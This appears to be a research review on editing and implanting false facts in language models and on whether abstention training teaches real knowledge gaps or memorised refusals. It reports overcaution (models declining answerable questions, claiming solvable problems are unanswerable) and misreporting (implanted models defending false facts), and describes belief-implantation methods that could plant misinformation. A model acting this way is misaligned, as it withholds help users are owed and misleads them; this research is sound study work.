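A signal based on unfamiliar words depends on the training data, so it is more than a memorised list of questions. But it works best when the data lacks a whole vocabulary. Removing one citizen's birthplace from the data leaves the word "born", the name of the city and probably both of her names as familiar as before.

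## When facts are edited

Unlearning tries to leave nothing where a fact used to be, whereas a knowledge edit puts a different answer there. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, write an edit as

(s, r, o → o*)

where s is the subject, r the relation, o the old object and o* the new one. The edit to Obama's birthplace is then

(Barack Obama, city of birth, Honolulu → Lisbon)

Developers can use edits to correct outdated facts without retraining a model. An attacker could use the same methods to plant misinformation, and safety researchers use them to study how a model behaves when it holds a false belief.

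### Two ways to replace a fact

Locate-and-edit methods start from the idea that feed-forward layers work like a lookup table. In such a layer, a matrix of weights W turns a key k, the representation of "Barack Obama", into a value v that leads later layers to "Honolulu". The method finds a value v* that leads to "Lisbon" and changes the matrix to W′ so that

W′k ≈ v*

while other keys should return nearly the same values as before. ROME, the best-known method, changes one layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. Two related methods, MEND and MALMEN, train a second network to work out the weight changes.

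In synthetic document fine-tuning, ordinary training instead determines which weights change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) first describe, in several paragraphs, a world where a false fact is true, such as one where bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than the real 350°F. A language model turns the description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The method can also be used for unlearning, by replacing a dangerous fact with a plausible falsehood.

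### Why an edit gives no warning

After the Obama edit, the name is as familiar to the model as before and the lookup returns a city, so nothing triggers a signal of missing knowledge.

Editing can even make a model more confident in the new fact than it was in the true one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 XL gave the original facts an average probability of 0.045 before editing and the new ones an average of 0.87 after editing with ROME. A model that abstained when its confidence was low would therefore abstain less often on the edited facts than on the true ones they replaced.

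An inserted falsehood can also fill a real gap in a model's knowledge. When Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about events after its cutoff, it declined to answer about half the time because the event was too recent. After they fine-tuned it on false accounts of such events, it declined only 20% of the time.

That leaves two kinds of clue. The new answer may conflict with related facts, or the change itself may leave a trace.

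### Conflicts with connected facts

If a model gives Lisbon as Obama's city of birth but the United States as his country of birth, its answers contradict each other, because Lisbon is in Portugal.

Zhong and colleagues tested how edits affect connected facts by linking two to four facts into a chain and asking a question that depends on all of them. For example, after an edit that changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and counted a question as answered correctly if the model got any of its three wordings right.

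MEMIT inserted 96% of the edited facts, but the model then correctly answered only 7% of the connected questions. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of them with the old facts. ROME also scored 7%, rising to 20% when the model reasoned step by step. These scores count only correct new answers, so they don't show how often the model still used the old fact.

Other work shows that the old fact often survives an edit. Holmov and colleagues used 3,000 edits to train a mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, then tested it on other edits. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer in 82% of cases. Results for two newer models and for MEMIT ranged from 68% to 79%. The mask could not have learned the original answers for edits it wasn't trained on, so they must have remained elsewhere in the model. The researchers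 conclude that ROME and MEMIT both make later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

Certain prompts can also bring back the old answer without any change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls this superficial editing and finds it in all six editing methods in its main comparison. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds that an edit may work through a shortcut that produces the new words without changing what the model treats as true. It recommends checking edited facts with true/false questions, such as whether Obama was born in Lisbon.

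An edited model therefore often holds two facts that conflict. But none of these tests requires it to notice the conflict, which would mean recalling both facts in the same response and recognising that they are inconsistent.

### Detecting an edit from outside

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of telling edited facts from unedited ones. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, using facts from zsRE and CounterFact. They kept only edits that still worked when they reworded the prompt.

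For each fact, a classifier received the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. It trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged facts that were edited and recall R is the share of edited facts that it flagged.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
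|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| No edit | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

The last row is a control in which the classifier received the same facts from the unedited model. It did no better than guessing, so the other scores reflect the edits and not the choice of facts. The lower scores are weaker than they look, because if half the facts are edited, flagging every fact gives an F1 of 67 (50% precision and 100% recall). The classifier was therefore excellent for ROME, fairly good for MEMIT, and of little use for MEND and MALMEN on CounterFact.

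Much of the signal is the model's unusual confidence in edited facts. Using the probabilities alone, the classifier still scored 96.4 for ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE. This signal may be weaker in newer models. Holmov and colleagues found that editing also raised probabilities in Llama 3.2, but only slightly compared with the variation between facts.

The classifier transferred well to some new settings. After training on edits to GPT-2 XL, it scored 95 on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version of the model, close to its original 96.6. When the collection of facts changed as well, scores stayed between 83 and 91 for ROME and between 70 and 77 for MEMIT, but fell as low as 7 for MALMEN. The researchers did not test whether a classifier trained on one editing method recognises edits made by another, and they left out edits made by fine-tuning.

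None of this shows that an edited model can report the edit. The classifier learned from labelled examples of edited and unedited facts, which the model never had.

### How firmly models hold implanted beliefs

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents leaves fewer conflicts, because the model also applies the false fact to related questions. A model trained on the 450°F claim uses it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts this way, most of them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how well the beliefs held up when challenged.

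One prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. In another test, a second language model argued against the false fact for four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept asserting the false fact and often tried to persuade the other model of it, citing invented details from the documents. Models that received the false fact only in a prompt gave it up much more easily.

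Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* similarly argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

Longer reasoning didn't help much. Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Having mentioned both temperatures, it could have told the user that they conflict.

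### Do activations mark the belief as false?

Slocum and colleagues first used probes trained to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. For most implanted facts, these probes classified the false version as true and the original as false.

They then looked for any difference a probe could use. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to pick out the false ones from a set that also included 20 facts the model had not been fine-tuned on. They implanted true facts as well so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting recent training, which can leave the kind of training-order trace described earlier. The probes caught most of the false facts on topics left out of their training, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

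Even the successful probes may not have detected disbelief. One probe relied partly on how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than normal web text.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for doubt more directly. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into the words they point towards. With it, they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while Qwen3-8B models wrote their answers. In a model fine-tuned on one false fact, the lens showed these words for other false facts, but not for the implanted one. The lens could miss doubt that takes some other form, but we would expect this result if the model has no internal signal that an implanted belief is false.

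In the same study, researchers asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Fine-tuning on a single false fact made the models worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. This ability also matters for ordinary gaps in knowledge, so an edit could make a model worse at recognising when it has never encountered a name, as well as giving it a wrong answer.

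### Asking models what was changed

Few researchers have directly asked models to report their own edits, and the closest tests involve fine-tuning, not changes to located weights.

Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it might be. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told the information was true. The subject was apparently prominent in the models' activations, and their answers did not depend on recognising a falsehood. Mixing in web pages and starting each document with a special tag almost eliminated these reports, but the false beliefs remained strong.

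That prominence is visible even when a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found this for five implanted facts by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. An edited model can't make this comparison itself because it has no copy of its earlier version.

Models don't seem to keep a record of a doubtful source either. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, models easily classified such documents as false. Yet training on them implanted all but the most implausible facts about as well as training without the warning.

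Training can greatly improve a model's reports of what it recently learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on 100 stories about one invented news event. When they asked a copy which headline it had been trained on, the answers scored 1.00 on a five-point scale. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the copies answer correctly. With the adapter, new copies scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma 3 4B.

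This shows that the weights contain usable information about the change, but the stories added an event rather than replacing a known fact, and the question assumed that something had changed. The skill was also narrow, since an adapter trained to report hidden topics scored only 1.08–1.25 on headlines.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to behaviours instead of facts and got broader results. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their trained behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. With one, the rate ranged from 38% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest.

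### What an honest report would be

If the Obama edit left no conflict and no usable trace, honesty can require no more than the answer "Lisbon". If the model still holds the old fact, it could answer "Lisbon" but add that this conflicts with Obama's birth in the United States and suggest that the user check. If it can detect a trace of the change, it could say that the answer may come from a later edit.

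To show that a model can give such reports, researchers would need edits that don't look suspicious in themselves. Any model might question "Lisbon" because it contradicts something so widely known. A better test would take a set of obscure people and replace the birthplaces of a random half with equally plausible ones. The edited model's reports should then be more accurate than those of an unedited model judging the same answers.

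The test also has to count false alarms. According to the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), asking a model whether it detected a change is unreliable because models tend to say yes. The model should stop reporting a change once the edit is undone, which would meet the causal standard for introspection.

A dummy edit would help show what a model's report of an edit depends on. Researchers could use ROME to insert a person's existing birthplace again, which changes the weights but not the fact. If the model flags dummy edits as well as real ones, it is detecting the change to its weights. If it flags only the real ones, it is more likely to be detecting a conflict.

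## Whether abstention training teaches a boundary or memorised refusals

After abstention training, a model may decline the question about Brenda Johnston because it detects that it lacks the answer, or because the question resembles others it was trained to decline.

### The argument for memorisation

The case for the second explanation rests on three premises.

1. **The labels describe one version of the model.** Developers test a model to decide which questions to pair with "I don't know". As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out, this ties the labels to the version they tested.
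2. **The text of a question predicts its label.** Meng and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of 0.98 from letter and word patterns alone. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark on remembering long conversations, a similar classifier reached 0.85. It managed only 0.66 when the answerable questions came from the same template as the unanswerable ones, so much of the cue was the template.
3. **Training rewards any rule that reproduces the labels.** The loss is the same whether the rule depends on the model's knowledge or on the wording.

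A model can therefore do well in abstention training even if its refusals don't depend on what it knows. The argument doesn't show that this happens in practice.

A simple formula shows where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose a model abstains when this score is above zero:

score = b + w₁ · gap + w₂ · cue

Here gap is 1 if the model lacks the answer and 0 if it has it, and cue is 1 if the question contains a typical sign of an unknown answer, such as a recent date. The term b is the model's general tendency to abstain. If the gap and the cue always occur together in the training data, only the sum of the weights w₁ and w₂ affects the score there. With b = −2 and weights that add up to 4, every unknown question scores +2 and every known one scores −2, however the 4 is divided between the weights.

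Suppose the developer then teaches the model one of the missing answers. The gap becomes 0 but the cue stays at 1. A model with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0 now scores −2 and answers, while one with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 4 still scores +2 and outputs "I don't know".

In real training data, some questions have the cue without the knowledge gap, or vice versa. Training on these questions pushes the model towards using the gap, but less strongly if the labels are unreliable, as they often are for questions the model gets right only some of the time.

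### What the two explanations predict

| Change | If the model uses the gap | If the model uses cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Same decision | Decision may change |
| Move to a new topic | Abstains where it lacks the answer | Abstains where it meets familiar cues |
| Add or remove an "Unknown" option | Little change | Possibly a large change |
| Add or remove the fact, keep the wording | Decision changes | Same decision |

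Only the last test in the table separates the explanations well. A model with a real signal of its gaps could still fail when the format changes if it has learned to express that signal in only one format. In the formula, a new format could shift b without changing w₁. A model could also pass the first three tests by using a cue that happens to work on many topics. Nearly all the published evidence concerns those three tests.

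### When an extra option changes the answer

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three models, including GPT-5.4 nano, on 1,000 true/false logic problems that could be solved from the prompt alone. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On the harder of the two problem sets, GPT-5.4 nano chose it 69% of the time.

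The word used for the abstention option hardly mattered. Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described its answer, "Cerulean", as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding an option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

The researchers then removed the option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the paper takes as evidence of a bias rather than an inability. But guessing on a true/false problem is right half the time. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't solve a problem, the share they could solve, s, satisfies

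s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.66

This gives s = 0.32, so the models could solve only about a third of the problems they declined. Even a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain if the user wants 75% confidence. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps, and far more on problems that had no definite answer. Much of their abstention may therefore have reflected real uncertainty, which they expressed through whatever option was available.

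In 94.6–100% of cases, models asked why they had abstained responded that the problem was unanswerable, although every problem had an answer. The paper suggests that fine-tuning causes this. Training examples of abstaining look the same whether the problem has no solution or is too hard for the model, so they don't teach the model the difference.

Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, found that abstention training itself creates a dependence on the "unknown" option. Rath fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on about 52,000 ordinary prompts, mixed with multiple-choice questions that gave too little information to pick an answer and had "unknown" marked as correct. The table shows how the resulting models handled 2,376 science questions, all of which had answers.

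| Training | Accuracy with no abstention option | Chooses the abstention option when offered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 14% |
| Ordinary prompts only | 76% | 3% |
| With 1% abstention examples | 77% | 63% |
| With 5% abstention examples | 76% | 85% |
| With 7% abstention examples | 75% | 95% |

The models could still answer the science questions when they had no option to decline. Rath calls their habit of declining such questions when given the option "option capture". Pairing each unanswerable question with a nearly identical answerable one reduced this habit, but the model still declined 36% of the science questions. Varying the format of the examples prevented it, but the model also stopped abstaining where it had appropriately done so before training.

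Rath's result is strong evidence that abstention training can teach a model to respond to a cue, at least if the model is small. Small models may be especially prone to this, since an untrained model with 360 million parameters chose to abstain on 93% of questions in a harder science test.

An instruction can act as a cue in the same way. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

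### Uneven abstention

If training teaches cues, models should abstain well on the kinds of question that their training data cover and poorly on others. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no agreed answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it. One dataset includes questions whose answers have changed since the model's cutoff.

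Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing details. Model size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. On the questions with changed answers, models that were more accurate overall tended to abstain less.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of a Llama model saved during Tulu 3 training to see what each stage contributes. Fine-tuning and preference training raised abstention on most kinds of question but lowered it on questions with missing context, which the researchers suspect were rare in the training data. This fits the cue explanation but doesn't rule out the other one, because noticing that a prompt omits the dog's weight is a different skill from noticing that one never learned a fact.

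Training models to reason had a more uniform effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%, even on mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often expressed doubt or invented the missing information, then gave a definite answer anyway. The researchers suggest that rewarding only correct answers biases models towards confident responses. The models they tested are older, but Thakur and colleagues also found in 2026 that extended reasoning often reduces abstention.

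### Transfer to new topics

The best-known early evidence against memorisation comes from R-Tuning, a 2023 method that trains models to label their answers as sure or unsure. Zhang and colleagues trained models on questions from half of a dataset's subject areas and tested them on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when a model assigns more confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

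With R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B's average precision on the new subjects was 77.3 for one dataset and 77.4 for another, compared with 64.1 and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. R-Tuning did better in four of six such comparisons, and the two exceptions involved smaller models. Training on five datasets together also improved results on a sixth, unseen dataset. The researchers concluded that declining to answer is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks.

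That conclusion is too strong for these results. If a model ranked its answers at random, its average precision would be about equal to its accuracy, so part of the gain in average precision may come from more accurate answers. The models also declined 87–99% of questions in three further datasets, but all of those questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

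In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers depend on a date. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the correct response is "No Answer". The model usually received a passage with the relevant facts, so it had to notice when the passage gave no answer for the period in question.

After training on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave exactly the right response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o. But how often it abstained depended strongly on the share of unanswerable questions in its training data. When the share was 12.4%, the model largely ignored the option to abstain, and when it was 50%, the model abstained on every question.

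Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on three datasets that don't depend on dates. The middle columns show the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, and the last column shows how often it abstained needlessly on SQuAD.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD | Needless, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 15% | 8% | 83% | 1,047 |
| Fine-tuned on easier questions | 18% | 12% | 69% | 665 |
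| Reinforcement learning on easier questions | 2% | 3% | 1% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 3% | 7% | 13% | 19 |
| Fine-tuned on easier questions | 14% | 17% | 69% | 330 |

The larger model's fine-tuning carried over best to SQuAD, where the model also reads a passage before answering. Even there, the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 91% to 76%. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the smaller model for abstaining correctly on questions about dates, yet it almost eliminated abstention on all three datasets. A model that had learned to recognise unanswerable questions in general should have kept that skill when the subject changed.

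A model trained to abstain can fail on a new dataset because it can't tell which questions to decline or because it sets the threshold in the wrong place. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) separates these failures. In its experiments, a small component attached to an unchanged 7-billion-parameter model learned to choose between answering and abstaining. When the component was trained on one dataset, its abstention score ranked questions in another with an AUROC of 0.93. But a component trained on a third dataset scored only 0.682 on its overall choices, slightly below the unchanged model's 0.702 when its prompt included an option to abstain. The paper traces the loss to the answers and the decision rule, not the abstention score. In the formula above, the component had learned a useful weight but a value of b that suited only its training data.

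Abstain-R1, the model trained to explain what is missing, shows a similar pattern. Its paper reports that the model abstained more on unanswerable questions about little-known facts, while needless abstentions rose modestly. On general knowledge, the paper describes the change as a stricter threshold for answering.

The most discouraging result comes from questions about Minecraft. Trust-Align 3B, one of the abstention-trained models that Thakur and colleagues tested, declined 395 of the 700 questions about older material. The model it was built from had answered 43% of those 395 correctly, and its overall score of 49% implies that it answered about 57% of the other 305 correctly. The questions that Trust-Align declined were therefore slightly harder on average, but the original model could answer many of them.

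### Better answers or better detection?

A model that makes fewer errors after abstention training hasn't necessarily become better at detecting its gaps, because the training may also improve its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate these effects. They call the share of questions that a model answers its coverage, c, and the share of those answers that are wrong its risk, r. Then

r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

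where r₀ is the model's original error rate, with no abstention. A is the net number of wrong answers that the method corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model originally gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it declines 300 questions, including 240 that it used to get wrong, and among the rest it corrects 35 more errors than it introduces. That leaves 400 − 240 − 35 = 125 errors in 700 answers, a risk of 17.9%. In the formula, A is 35/700 = 0.05 and D is 240/300 = 0.8.

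TruthRL, which penalises errors during reinforcement learning, was compared with a method that leaves the model unchanged and withholds its least confident answers until it answers the same share of questions as TruthRL. The results are averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Method | D, share of declined questions originally wrong | A, gain from better answers |
|---|---|---|
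| Unchanged model, probability of its answer | 59.5% | 0 |
| Unchanged model, semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. With this as its confidence estimate, the unchanged model was as good as TruthRL at choosing which questions to decline, so TruthRL's remaining advantage came from its better answers.

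This result gives some support to both sides. Declining at random would give a D equal to the original error rate, roughly 55% in the published figures, so TruthRL's abstentions were far from arbitrary. But the training doesn't appear to have added information, because an unchanged model already contained enough to do equally well. Training may have connected that information to the words "I don't know", but the averages can't confirm this, because a model that used good cues could reach the same figure.

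Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained models only to answer correctly, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, risk was 1.5 points lower on average than with TruthRL, and the method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but a probe fitted afterwards still worked. Even if abstention training does teach a model to base what it says on a real signal, later training may change how that signal appears in its activations, so that what the model says no longer reflects it.

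### Which training examples produce abstention

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to trace its abstentions back to particular training examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this with influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one training example would affect a model's behaviour. For an example z,

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

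where θ is the model's weights, f measures how likely the model makes abstentions on 300 chosen questions, L is the training loss on z, and H describes how the slope of the total loss changes as the weights change. A positive influence predicts that giving the example more weight will increase abstention.

The researchers calculated this for the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Many of the most influential examples involved unanswerable requests. In one, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the response explains that she is fictional. In another, which was predicted to reduce abstention, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compares them.

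The models were then retrained with 2.5% of the data changed. Deleting influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Keeping the questions in those examples but replacing the responses with abstentions made the models abstain more, and replacing the responses with direct answers made the models abstain less. Both kinds of rewriting had larger effects than rewriting the same number of random examples.

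The researchers didn't check whether the models knew the answers before rewriting the responses. The changes left each model's pretraining untouched, so its knowledge should have stayed nearly the same while its abstention rate moved both up and down. The effects were largest on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two kinds used to select the examples, and much smaller on questions with missing context. We would expect this pattern if models learn when to abstain partly by kind of question. However, the tests didn't include facts that a model had never learned, so they can't show whether abstentions on those facts follow the same pattern.

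The choice of abstention examples also matters. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trains models to answer only when a passage supports the answer. When the researchers used random, irrelevant documents in the abstention examples, the model learned what they call "a generic refusal association" instead of checking whether a passage answered the question. Using relevant passages that lack the answer removes irrelevance as an easy cue for refusing.

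### A mixture of signals and cues

The evidence fits a mixture of boundary learning and memorised refusals better than either alone. In the formula, b, w₁ and w₂ can all be non-zero for the same model, and the weights can vary by topic and format. Rath's models relied on whether an option was present, whereas the component in *You Only Pass Once* learned a ranking that worked on another dataset. A model may therefore use a real signal for some questions and a cue for others.

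Names are the most plausible case of a real signal of what a model knows, since Ferrando and colleagues found that features from pretraining could affect whether a chat model declined questions about unknown people. Dates and formats are more likely to be cues that trigger memorised refusals. GPT-5 denied knowing almost every share price it was asked about, which could reflect a rule about a whole kind of fact. The same model could use such a rule for share prices and still recognise when a name is unfamiliar.

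A shared tendency to decline would explain why abstention often rises on answerable and unanswerable questions together. Itai and colleagues describe a 2026 study that found distinct directions for several kinds of refusal. Steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between appropriate and needless refusals. The study attributes this to a shared core with additional parts for each kind. If abstention training mainly strengthened the shared core, it would raise b, and the model would decline more questions, whether or not it could answer them.

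The mixed view also predicts that a model may only partly stop declining a question after a developer adds the missing fact. With b = −2 and w₁ = w₂ = 2, learning the answer lowers the score from +2 to 0, which is borderline, so the model might answer one wording of the question and decline another. This partial change would be hard to explain if the model used only the gap or only the cue.

### The deciding experiment

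To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to change a model's knowledge without giving it new examples of when to abstain. They could do this by extending the test proposed earlier for invented people:

1. Train a model on documents about half of the people.
2. Train it to answer questions about those people and abstain on the others. Leave some people in each half out of this step, so that the model can't pass just by memorising names.
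3. Train it on plain documents about some of the people it didn't know, and use unlearning to remove what it knows about some of the others.
4. Ask the original questions again, and use multiple-choice questions with no abstention option to check that the model's knowledge has changed.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of abstention at the end. The last column covers the failure that SEAT describes, in which training on new facts makes a model stop abstaining altogether.

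| People | Abstention before | After, if it follows knowledge | After, if refusals are memorised | After, if abstention is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts added | High | Low | High | Low |
| Still unknown | High | High | High | Low |
| Facts removed | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Still known | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The test needs a comparison group of people whose facts the model still doesn't know. Suppose abstention falls from 90% to 20% for the people whose facts were added. If it falls only to 85% for those still unknown, the difference between the two drops is 70 − 5 = 65 points, and the model's reports have largely followed its knowledge. If it falls to 20% for both groups, the difference is zero, and the model abstains less whether or not it knows the facts.

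Removing facts is a harder test than adding them. Training on a document that says where someone was born directly teaches the model to produce a city after that person's name, which could override a memorised "I don't know" even if the model has no signal for gaps in its knowledge. Unlearning that only weakens an answer gives no such help, so to pass, the model would have to start abstaining on questions it had learned to answer. The unlearning method must not itself train refusals. Researchers should also try several methods, because a method might damage the signal along with the fact.

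A further group would show whether the model tracks which facts it has learned or only which names it recognises. The researchers could give the model documents that mention some unknown people's jobs but not their birthplaces. A model that only recognises names would start inventing birthplaces for these people, as it might invent details of the famous actor's wedding. To test whether the model relies on cues such as birth year, the researchers could also give most of the unknown people recent birth years and see whether it treats the few exceptions differently.

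Adding the facts should be practical. Zheng and colleagues found that four to six articles per event, or about 4,000 to 6,000 words, were enough to give Llama 3.1 8B some knowledge of events they had invented. However, their training method, Synapse, included abstention examples in the update, and the model abstained more often as the share of those examples rose.

*SEAT* comes closer. After its models learned new facts, human judges accepted over 95% of the models' responses to unverifiable questions as accurate admissions of ignorance. But the method deliberately limits how much training can change a model's existing behaviour, so the result shows that developers can preserve abstention on facts the model still lacks. It doesn't test whether a model would start abstaining on a fact it had lost.
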